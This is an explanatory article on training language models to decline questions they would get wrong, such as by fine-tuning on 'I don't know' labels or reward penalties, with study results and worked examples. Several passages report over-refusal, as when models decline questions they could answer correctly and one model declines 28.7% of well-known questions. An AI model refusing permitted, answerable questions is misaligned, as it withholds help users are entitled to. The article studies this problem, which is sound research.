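# Controlling how a language model answers particular kinds of question, and training it not to hallucinate on them

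## What it means to control a model by kind of question

A large language model is a program that learns from text to produce more text. It will attempt almost any question, and when it has no answer it often hallucinates, which means it gives a fluent, confident answer that is false or has no support. Developers can try to suppress hallucination on all questions at once, or they can change the model's behaviour on one kind of question and leave the rest as it was. For example, a developer may want the model to reply "I don't know" when a user asks who won an election held after the model's cutoff, the date its training data end, but still name the winners of earlier elections.

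In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built training data for this case. They had a large open model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, write questions from news articles. They paired about 2,000 questions from articles published after the cutoff with refusals, and about 2,000 from earlier articles with answers. The answerable questions are contrast examples, which resemble the questions to decline but which the model should answer. Without them, training made a smaller Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training) decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. A change like this on questions outside the chosen category is called spillover.

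Models on the market in 2025 already behaved somewhat as the developer in this case would want, though very unevenly. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events, told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating, and looked for dates at which their answers suddenly got worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of the questions about events after its last such date, December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% past its own break and Google's small Gemma 3 4B only 12.6%, so both answered most questions about events that their training data probably did not cover. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 28.7% of the questions about events before February 2023, where its knowledge was best, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 5.9% before its break and Gemma 0.4%. Claude may have been unable to answer some of those early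 questions, but it declined the others unnecessarily.

### How a model learns to guess

In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples, teaches it to do so. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) describe the usual order in *AbstentionBench*: training on instructions with good responses, then optimisation on human feedback and, more recently, rewards for answers that a program can verify.

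A model learns nearly all of its facts in pretraining, and *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of hallucination on this. An ordinary fine-tuning example is a question with its correct answer, written by someone who knew the answer, without considering whether the model did. Training makes each token of the answer more probable, given what precedes it. If the pretrained model already has the fact, the example teaches it to give that fact in the right format. If the fact is missing, training adjusts the model in the same way, and the habit of giving a definite answer carries over to new questions. "I don't know" is never a target, so training never makes it more probable.

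Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks also encourage guessing. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point on average, while an honest "I don't know" scores nothing. A developer who tunes a model to score higher on that benchmark therefore trains it to guess. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored rather than add more tests for hallucination.

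### Ways to define the category

Before any training, somebody has to decide which questions the model should decline, and the vocabulary needs a little care. Refusal means declining for any reason. Abstention is narrower: the model declines because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Safety is where they come apart. A driver asks how to silence the seat-belt warning in a car, an example from *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024); an assistant with the manual to hand might decline all the same, and that would be a refusal but not an abstention. (Usage varies. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, call both of them abstention.)

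A category can group questions by topic, such as drug doses or living people, or by form, such as requests for an exact date, requests for a citation, or questions with several nested clauses. Anyone can tell from the wording which questions belong, without knowing anything about the model. But the model will get many of those questions right, and a rule against answering any question in the category blocks the right answers along with the wrong ones.

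Grouping questions by answerability comes closer to the actual reason for declining. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, which they say overlap. Nobody may know the answer, or the question may rest on a false premise. The answer may have changed since pretraining, or depend on personal viewpoint. The context may lack a necessary detail, as when a dog's owner gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but leaves out its weight. Or the user's intention may be unclear. A model that handles one scenario may fail on another. The models they tested abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions where they should have abstained.

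Different unanswerable questions also need different replies. The dog's owner needs a question in return. A user who asks when Amelia Earhart became a famous pastry chef needs to hear that she was an aviator and never a pastry chef. *VISTA* (2025) doesn't count such corrections as abstentions because they neither refuse nor express uncertainty, whereas Jain and colleagues count them as refusals. Two studies that report a "refusal rate" may therefore have counted different things. A model can also have different reasons for answering "I don't know". *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) includes a recipe for training pairs about invented events, for a model whose stated cutoff is December 2035. If the event is dated after the cutoff, the preferred reply explains this. If it is dated between 2030 and 2035, inside the training period, the preferred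 reply is that there is no record of the event. In both cases, the reply to avoid is a confident invention.

Questions can also be categorized by whether the model answers them correctly. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question known if the model answered it correctly before the intervention, and unknown if it answered incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues sort their training questions this way, by running the model once over the whole set and comparing its answers with the key. This definition is more directly tied to hallucination than any other, but the categories differ from one model to the next and can't be determined from a question's wording.

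A cutoff date is a rough shortcut for linking the date in a question to what the model knows. Pęzik and colleagues put the likely end of Llama 3.3's knowledge of the news at October 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on dated American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, although Meta gives the cutoff as December 2023. The date at which a model's knowledge ends seems to depend on the subject. Asking the model what it knows does not settle the matter either. After the researchers set aside facts that OpenAI's GPT-5 could get by repeating the previous month's figure, it chose the right value for 76% of the rest, yet it claimed to know only 38% of all the facts.

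Wen and colleagues combine these considerations in a formula. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *y*, *a*(*x*) scores how answerable the question is, *c*(*x*, *y*) how confident the model is in the answer, and *h* how well the question and answer accord with human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system declines if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, it follows whatever rule its designer has chosen. In practice, it matters that *a* can be scored from the question alone, whereas *c* also requires a particular model and its answer.

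Working datasets tend to mix the principles. CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, sorts the requests that a model should decline into five categories with 26 subcategories:

- Humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for instance by asking for its personal opinion on climate change.
- Indeterminate requests have no settled answer.
- Incomplete requests lack a necessary detail or, like the one about Earhart, rest on a false premise.
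- Safety requests could lead to harm.
- Unsupported requests call for something the model does not have, such as news from after its cutoff.

The kinds of question overlap. Jain and colleagues noticed that many of the humanizing requests ask for stock recommendations, which a model could equally decline because it has no live prices or cannot see the user's portfolio. Their baseline also qualifies the account of guessing, which idealises fine-tuning data as always showing an answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a general collection of conversations, without adding any refusals, and the model still declined 69% of the humanizing requests and 38% of the incomplete ones. Ordinary chat data evidently leave some tendency to decline in place, though it is uneven.

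### Which questions go with hallucination

If certain features of a question reliably went with wrong answers, a developer could use them to define the category without looking inside the model. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, searched for such features in 369,837 queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They produced six paraphrases of each query and had the model answer every one. An automatic score, based mainly on another language model's verdict, marked each answer as hallucinated or not. A query counted as safe if it had no hallucinated answers, borderline if it had one to three, and risky if it had four or more. The researchers also had a language model label the queries for 17 features of wording and meaning, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature shifted the odds towards a riskier class.

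A lack of specificity in the query raised the odds of hallucination most, by a factor of 2.38. Complicated clauses raised them by a factor of 1.76 and negation by 1.36. Queries with a clear, retrievable answer had a third of the odds of the others. How specialised the subject was made practically no difference (a factor of 1.003), so specialisation alone is a poor guide. The effect varied between datasets, though, so some subjects may still carry more risk.

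These queries come from 13 question-answering datasets that include science exams, so the researchers' term "real-world queries" is a loose one. The figures are associations for one model in English. They are not adjusted for which dataset a query came from, though the main effects kept their direction when the researchers dropped the datasets one at a time. A factor of 2.38 is also only a tendency, so a developer who made the model decline every vague question would probably lose many good answers along with the bad ones.

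### Counting the outcomes

However the developer defines the category, each question in it is either known or unknown to the model, and the model either answers or declines. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After an intervention, it declines 30 of the questions it had gotten wrong and 9 of those it had gotten right.

| | Model answers | Model declines |
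|---|---|---|
| Known questions (60) | 51 right answers kept | 9 right answers lost |
| Unknown questions (40) | 10 wrong answers left | 30 wrong answers avoided |

Wrong answers fall from 40 to 10, and right answers from 60 to 51. The answer rate, the share of questions that the model answers, drops from 100% to 61%. Accuracy among answered questions rises from 60% to about 84% (51 of 61). The 9 lost right answers, 15% of the known questions, are due to over-refusal, which means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly and acceptably. The table assumes that the model still gets a known question right whenever it answers. An and Xu separately count the known questions that the model now gets wrong, because training can damage the model's knowledge as well as stop the model from using it.

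Accuracy among answers is easy to misread, because a model that answered only one question in a hundred, and got it right, would score 100%. But the measure also reflects how well a model chooses which questions to decline. In the example, the rise from 60% to 84% comes entirely from that choice. If the model had declined 39 questions at random, it would have lost about 23 right answers and avoided about 16 wrong ones, and its accuracy among answers would have stayed at 60%.

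To guard against lopsided results, An and Xu combine scores for helpfulness and truthfulness using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers it averages. Helpfulness is the harmonic mean of the share of answers that are right (51 of 61 in the example) and the share of known questions that still get a right answer (51 of 60). Truthfulness is the harmonic mean of the share of declined questions that were unknown (30 of 39) and the share of unknown questions that the model declined (30 of 40). The example gets 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.76 for truthfulness, which combine to 0.80. A model that declined every question, or none, would get zero overall.

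Real models differ widely in how often they decline to answer and how often they answer wrongly. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions with three possible outcomes: right, wrong and "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that a model should get as many right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post with the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's models on it. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini ranks higher. Among the questions each model answered, the newer one was right about 46% of the time and the older one about 24%. Because these are different models, the gap does not measure the effect of any single intervention.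 A developer who can adjust how readily a model declines will get a range of such results, one for each setting.

Developers can try to make a model decline questions it would get wrong, while still answering those it would get right, in four ways. They can fine-tune it on examples of when to say "I don't know", or reward abstention in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's own attempts. They can steer the model as it runs by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question. They can also set a threshold for declining that can be adjusted after training, for instance on the special refusal tokens that Jain and colleagues trained with CoCoNot. Researchers disagree about whether a model can tell which questions it will get wrong, whether control affects the whole chosen category and nothing outside it, whether it lasts, and how much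 it reduces helpfulness. Most of their evidence comes from short factual questions and from open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

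## The case for fine-tuning on examples of when to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to make a model abstain, because the developer writes the replies the model should give and trains it on them. Supporters believe that a model responds to unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in its fine-tuning examples. If the developer changes the replies to the unfamiliar questions in the training set to "I don't know", the model should learn to give that reply to new unfamiliar questions.

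### Training on facts that the model lacks

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early version of the argument in a 2023 talk on training models with human feedback. Like Zhang and colleagues, he traced hallucination to fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know. By the same reasoning, training a model to say "I don't know" when it does know the answer teaches it to withhold what it knows.

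In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S. They drew questions from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted a question as unknown only if the model never answered it correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, paired every question with its correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on each set for up to 50 passes.

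The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and until then the unknown examples did almost no harm. The damage came with further training. Gekhman and colleagues summarised it in a regression:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy on that mix did fall by about that much, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the fiftieth pass.

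No test question appeared in training, so much of this loss concerns facts the model already had. The effect was largest when the researchers trained on unknown questions alone. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best then fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end of training. The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from the training set, though it was less than half as large there, so training on unfamiliar places can apparently make a model hallucinate about founders.

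This result, from one model answering short questions, suggests stopping training early, but later work makes that remedy look less safe. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examines the long, carefully written answers that developers use to make assistants informative. One such answer, from a dataset called LIMA, supports a claim about brain cells by citing "(Klämbt, 2009)", a reference that few models are likely to have learned. Wu and colleagues scored how uncertain a model was about each claim in the training answers, removed the most uncertain quarter, and had another model rewrite what was left. After only three passes over one unfiltered dataset, Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies in which about 50% of the claims were true. Removing the uncertain claims from training raised this to about 71%, but GPT-4o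 rated the answers as less informative. For Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model, truthfulness rose by only about 5 points.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried the remedy that Schulman's argument suggests, replacing the answers to all the unknown questions in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". At the peak, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Further training left that accuracy unchanged. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. So relabelling removed far more wrong answers than right ones.

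### The blind guess

Why should a few thousand relabelled examples change what a model does on questions it has never seen? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper that had circulated since 2024, offer an explanation. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target reply. On a familiar question, the model can lower the loss by connecting the question to its answer. On an unfamiliar question it has little to connect. It can still lower the average loss by learning which replies are common among the unfamiliar examples, and giving those replies whatever the question is. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

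*P*<sub>unf</sub> = argmin<sub>*P*</sub> Σ *L*(*P*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the target reply for example *i*, *L* is the loss, and *P* is a single distribution over replies that ignores the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the minimum is simply the frequency of each reply among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose that half of them have the answer B and half C. A guess split evenly between B and C has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whereas a guess spread over A, B, C and D has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Training will favour the first. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on this learned guess when it later meets an unfamiliar question.

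To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B twice on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. In the first run, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the familiar examples kept that even spread, but the target for unfamiliar examples was B half the time and C the other half. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards equal odds on all four letters, while the second model's moved towards half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D. The runs differed only in the targets for unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference in predictions.

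They then trained three models on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question and gave more wrong answers as the questions got harder for it. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but attached to random questions, and how often it abstained was unrelated to how familiar a question was. The phrase therefore has to be attached to questions the model can't answer, rather than just appear often. Mistral 7B behaved the same way.

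Blind guessing may not be the only cause of hallucinated answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This would produce particular wrong answers instead of an average over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues also concede that their account best describes entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

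### R-Tuning and its variants

The best-known recipe of this kind is R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, before either of these experiments. It has three steps:

1. Split the training questions into known and unknown by checking the pretrained model's answers against the key.
2. Add "I am sure" to the correct answer for each known question and "I am unsure" to the correct answer for each unknown one.
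3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

After training, the model first answers the question and is then prompted to say how sure it is, so the developer can hold back answers it marks as unsure. In this main version, the model still trains on correct answers to questions it got wrong, which is the practice Schulman warned about. Gekhman's results suggest that this would do little harm, because Zhang and colleagues made only one pass over the data. They also describe a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later researchers usually mean something like this variant when they compare their methods with "R-Tuning".

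The results were good but not uniform. Zhang and colleagues measured whether models gave right answers with higher confidence than wrong ones, on a score where 100 is perfect. On one dataset's questions about subjects missing from the training data, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77 after R-Tuning and 64 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion version scored 75 after R-Tuning and 78 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion model also declined 97% of a set of questions with false premises after R-Tuning, against 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, that set contains only questions a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

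Answer keys are expensive, and some questions don't have one. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version that splits the data without a key. It asks the model each question ten times and computes the entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of ln 2. It then marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure". This worked about as well as the original and often better, but always marking half the questions is crude. If the model could answer nine questions in ten correctly, many of those would still be marked as unsure.

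Plain entropy also treats different wordings as different answers. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" would count as disagreement. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, group the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other. If *M* sampled answers fall into groups of sizes *n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the semantic entropy is

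*SE* = −Σ (*n*<sub>*i*</sub>/*M*) log(*n*<sub>*i*</sub>/*M*)

The method assigns the label "I don't know the answer" to questions with entropy above a chosen threshold and keeps the model's own usual answer for the rest. Tjandra and colleagues report up to 30.1% fewer hallucinations than the two R-Tuning methods when Llama 3 8B answered in full sentences, and up to 8.7% fewer when it answered in a few words. However, if the model repeats the same mistake ten times, the entropy is zero and the mistake becomes a training target. The method also still needs some questions with known answers, which the researchers used to find the threshold that worked best.

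Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, still checked the model's answers against an answer key, but asked each question ten times to account for partial knowledge. One question asks for the name of a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model answers Gimli three times and gives a wrong answer seven times. Their simplest method counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, so it trains the model to answer Gimli. A second method trains the model to answer Gimli but add that it isn't completely sure. A third turns the ten samples into ten training examples, three that answer Gimli and seven that decline to answer.

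Llama 2 Chat 13B declined 48% of the unknown questions in TriviaQA and 10% of the known ones when trained with the simplest method, and 68% and 16% when trained with the third. The difference was much larger on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the researchers designed so that the model could not know the answers. The model declined 34% of these with the simplest method, 80% with the second, which only adds words of doubt to the answers, and 86% with the third. It therefore seems to learn more about where its knowledge ends if the training data show degrees of certainty.

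Yang and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the correct answer to every question, including the roughly 25% whose answers it was unlikely to know. This model scored 88% on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly. They take this as support for Schulman's explanation.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

These recipes are a few years old, and most of the models they were tested on are older. More recent work keeps the idea but questions the labels. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) argues that sorting questions by whether the model answers them correctly ties the skill to particular facts. A model trained this way may learn a list of things it doesn't know without learning to notice when it doesn't know something.

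Their alternative, a dataset called HypoTermInstruct, uses invented terms. The researchers searched for each term with three search engines and in a large collection of training text, and kept 676 that appeared in none of them. Each question about an invented term also contains a real one, and the sample reply explains the real term and states that the other is unknown. Other questions contain only real terms, and the model should just answer them. No model can have been trained on the invented terms, so the same data suit any model without first testing its knowledge.

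The researchers used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each in its pretrained and instruction-tuned forms. For each of these four, they drew 100 random training configurations and ran every configuration twice, once with only general instruction data and once with HypoTermInstruct replacing about 13% of that data. The total amount of data stayed the same, so the two runs in each of the 400 pairs differed only in which data they used.

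On new questions about invented terms, the median gain was about 25 points for Gemma but at most 1.2 for Llama. Part of Gemma's gain may be due to the scoring, which requires an answer to mention both terms, since Gemma's answers on this test grew by more than 40%. FactScore, which checks the individual claims in a longer text, is a better test of a general skill, and there the median gains were consistent but tiny, between 0.4 and 0.9 points for all four models. The pretrained versions also lost about 2 points on a safety test. Training on invented terms clearly taught Gemma to recognise them, but there is little evidence that it teaches a model to recognise ignorance in general.

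*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the labels are also noisy. A model may get an answer right by luck, or know the answer but give it in the wrong format. Similar questions near the boundary between known and unknown then get opposite labels, and the model learns an inconsistent rule.

To find the clear cases, An and colleagues look at the model's activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations at the last word of a question whether the model will answer it correctly. If **x** is the vector of activations, and the probe has learned weights **w** and a constant *b*, the signed distance from the dividing line is

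*d*(**x**) = (**w** · **x** + *b*) / ‖**w**‖

A large positive value means the model probably knows the answer, and a large negative value means it probably doesn't. Values near zero are the gray zone in the paper's title. The researchers keep only the quarter of the questions whose values are farthest from zero. They pair the positive ones with their correct answers and the negative ones with "I don't know".

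The method beat R-Tuning on all four of their question sets, with both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They trained on TriviaQA. The results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, show where the gain came from. The scores are An and Xu's measures of helpfulness, truthfulness and the two combined.

| Method | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites abstention, no training | 61.4 | 56.3 | 58.7 |
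| R-Tuning with "I don't know" labels | 47.0 | 78.1 | 58.7 |
| Labels from the probe, all questions kept | 51.6 | 79.1 | 62.5 |
| Labels from the probe, gray zone removed | 54.0 | 78.4 | 64.0 |

R-Tuning made the model much more truthful here, but reduced its helpfulness so much that the overall result was about the same as with a simple prompt. Most of the improvement over R-Tuning came from using the probe to choose the labels, and removing the gray zone added less. With Qwen on TriviaQA, however, the probe's labels alone did worse than R-Tuning, and the improvement came from removing the gray zone. Even the best version was less helpful than the prompt.

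### Aiming the recipe at one category

All these studies train a model to abstain on whatever it doesn't know. A developer who wants to change its behaviour on one kind of question has to choose the examples differently. Suppose that the model should stop inventing the authors of scientific papers but otherwise stay as it is. A small sample of the training set might look like this:

| Question | Earlier answer | Training target | Purpose |
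|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know"? | Wrong: Jacob Devlin and colleagues | I don't know who wrote that paper. | Unknown, in the category |
| Who wrote "Tidal Grammars for Sleeping Networks"? | An invented author | I don't know of a paper with that title. | Invented title, in the category |
| Who wrote "Attention Is All You Need"? | Right | Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, in 2017. | Contrast example: known, in the category |
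| What is "Attention Is All You Need" about? | Right | It introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks. | Contrast example: same paper, different question |
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | Right | Jane Austen. | Contrast example: same wording, different subject |
| Make this sentence more polite. | Acceptable | The model's earlier reply | Ordinary request, to keep other behaviour in place |

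The two real paper titles in the authorship questions and the wrong answer come from an illustration by Yang and colleagues, and the other rows are made up. Without the third row, the model could learn to decline every question about who wrote a paper. The fourth and fifth rows should keep it from declining just because a question contains the title or the words "who wrote".

Unknown questions outside the category are harder to handle. If the developer includes them with correct answers, the model trains on facts it lacks. If the developer answers them with "I don't know", the category grows. If the developer leaves them out, the only unfamiliar examples in the set all end in "I don't know". Kang's hypothesis suggests that this could become the model's blind guess, and nothing in the hypothesis limits that guess to questions about papers. Gekhman's finding that harm spread from one kind of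 question to another also suggests that "I don't know" could spread beyond the category. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations everywhere may welcome this, but would no longer be controlling the model's answers by category.

### Do these models decline too much?

Critics of supervised fine-tuning argue that a model can fit the examples without learning to judge what it knows. It may memorise which wordings and subjects came with refusals, and decline anything similar. Kang's run with random labels shows the worry is reasonable, since the model learned to refuse regardless of what it knew. Good labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. When Yang and colleagues moved their ten-sample method from TriviaQA to questions from another source, the share of known questions that the model declined rose from 16% to 24%.

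Supporters have three main replies, and the best tested is to add contrast examples. Jain and colleagues needed these to keep a model from declining to answer ordinary trivia. HypoTermInstruct's questions about real terms may have the same effect. After training, the models said they lacked information about a real term slightly more often, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but they ignored the terms less often and gave substantive answers to a larger share of questions.

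A second reply is to limit how much training can change the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can express the correction as the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000. With so few numbers to adjust, training should be less likely to make the model memorise individual refusals or to disturb unrelated behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiments described here don't establish it. Kang, Tjandra and Uluoglakci all used LoRA, but their main comparisons were between different training data and labels, not between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Tjandra and colleagues used it because they were short of computing power. A small correction can also make a model decline everything.

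The third reply is to weight the examples, so that an error on a contrast example counts for more in the loss than an error on a refusal, or a doubtful label counts for less than a clear one. In the extreme case the weight is zero, as when An and colleagues drop the gray zone. The ten-sample method of Yang and colleagues is milder, and counts the question about the dwarf three parts towards answering and seven towards declining. That weighting made the model decline more unknown questions, but also more known ones. Weighting can therefore make a model answer more or decline more, and it reduces over-refusal only if it favours the right examples.

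Long answers are also a problem for all three. A biography may contain ten facts that the model knows and two that it doesn't, so "I don't know" is the wrong label for the whole biography. The training example should be a version that leaves out only those two facts, which Wu and colleagues had a language model write. Kang and colleagues considered such replies too hard to collect and used reinforcement learning for long answers instead, because it needs only a score for what the model writes.

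## The case for rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supporters of rewarding abstention think models guess because of how training and tests score them. If so, the developer should change the score each kind of reply gets.

### What tests pay for

Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still lead it to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

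A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing. Asking for honesty doesn't always help either. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal resembles exams that subtract marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The instructions for each test question would state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*. The researchers want the target stated because one model could then do best at every target, by answering more or less readily as the target changes. If the instructions don't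 state the penalty, a model can only make one compromise between giving more right answers and giving fewer wrong ones.

### When an answer is worth giving

The same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let a right answer earn 1. Suppose first that a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *a*. Answering then earns *p* on average, which is more than abstaining earns when *p* > *a*. If abstaining earns 0.3, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 30%.

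Now suppose that abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*. Answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

A cost of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a cost of 3 at 75% and a cost of 9 at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

A developer could in principle make the model more cautious on one kind of question by giving each category its own *k*. The categories and values below are invented for illustration.

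| Category | Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia | 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
| Historical dates | 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| Drug doses | 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

If the model has a 70% chance of being right on each question, it should answer the film question and decline the other two. The grader needs category labels only during training, but afterwards the model has to recognise the category from the question. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they call this impractical for a shared benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A developer training a model for one application knows more about all three.

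### From payoffs to a trained model

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with *k* = 1, so that a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Their training method, group relative policy optimisation, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question.
2. The grader gives each reply *i* a reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>.
3. The method compares each reward with the others in the group, by computing an advantage *A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation.
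4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the model answers a question wrongly three times and abstains once. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more probable. If the grader instead gave −1 to every reply that isn't right, all four would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the question. If two replies are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the mean is 0.25, so the abstention is below average and becomes less probable. Abstention therefore becomes more probable whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the 50% threshold again, but the model never has to calculate a probability to apply it.

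Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a larger Llama model as the grader. They tested the trained models on CRAG and three other sets. These are Llama's averages when it had to answer from memory, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know", no training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
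| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The model declined about equally often after R-Tuning and after training with the three-valued reward, but with the reward it lost far fewer right answers and gave fewer wrong ones. Qwen lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. When Llama could consult web pages, the reward cut its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, improved less. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average, and it got about 51% right before and after.

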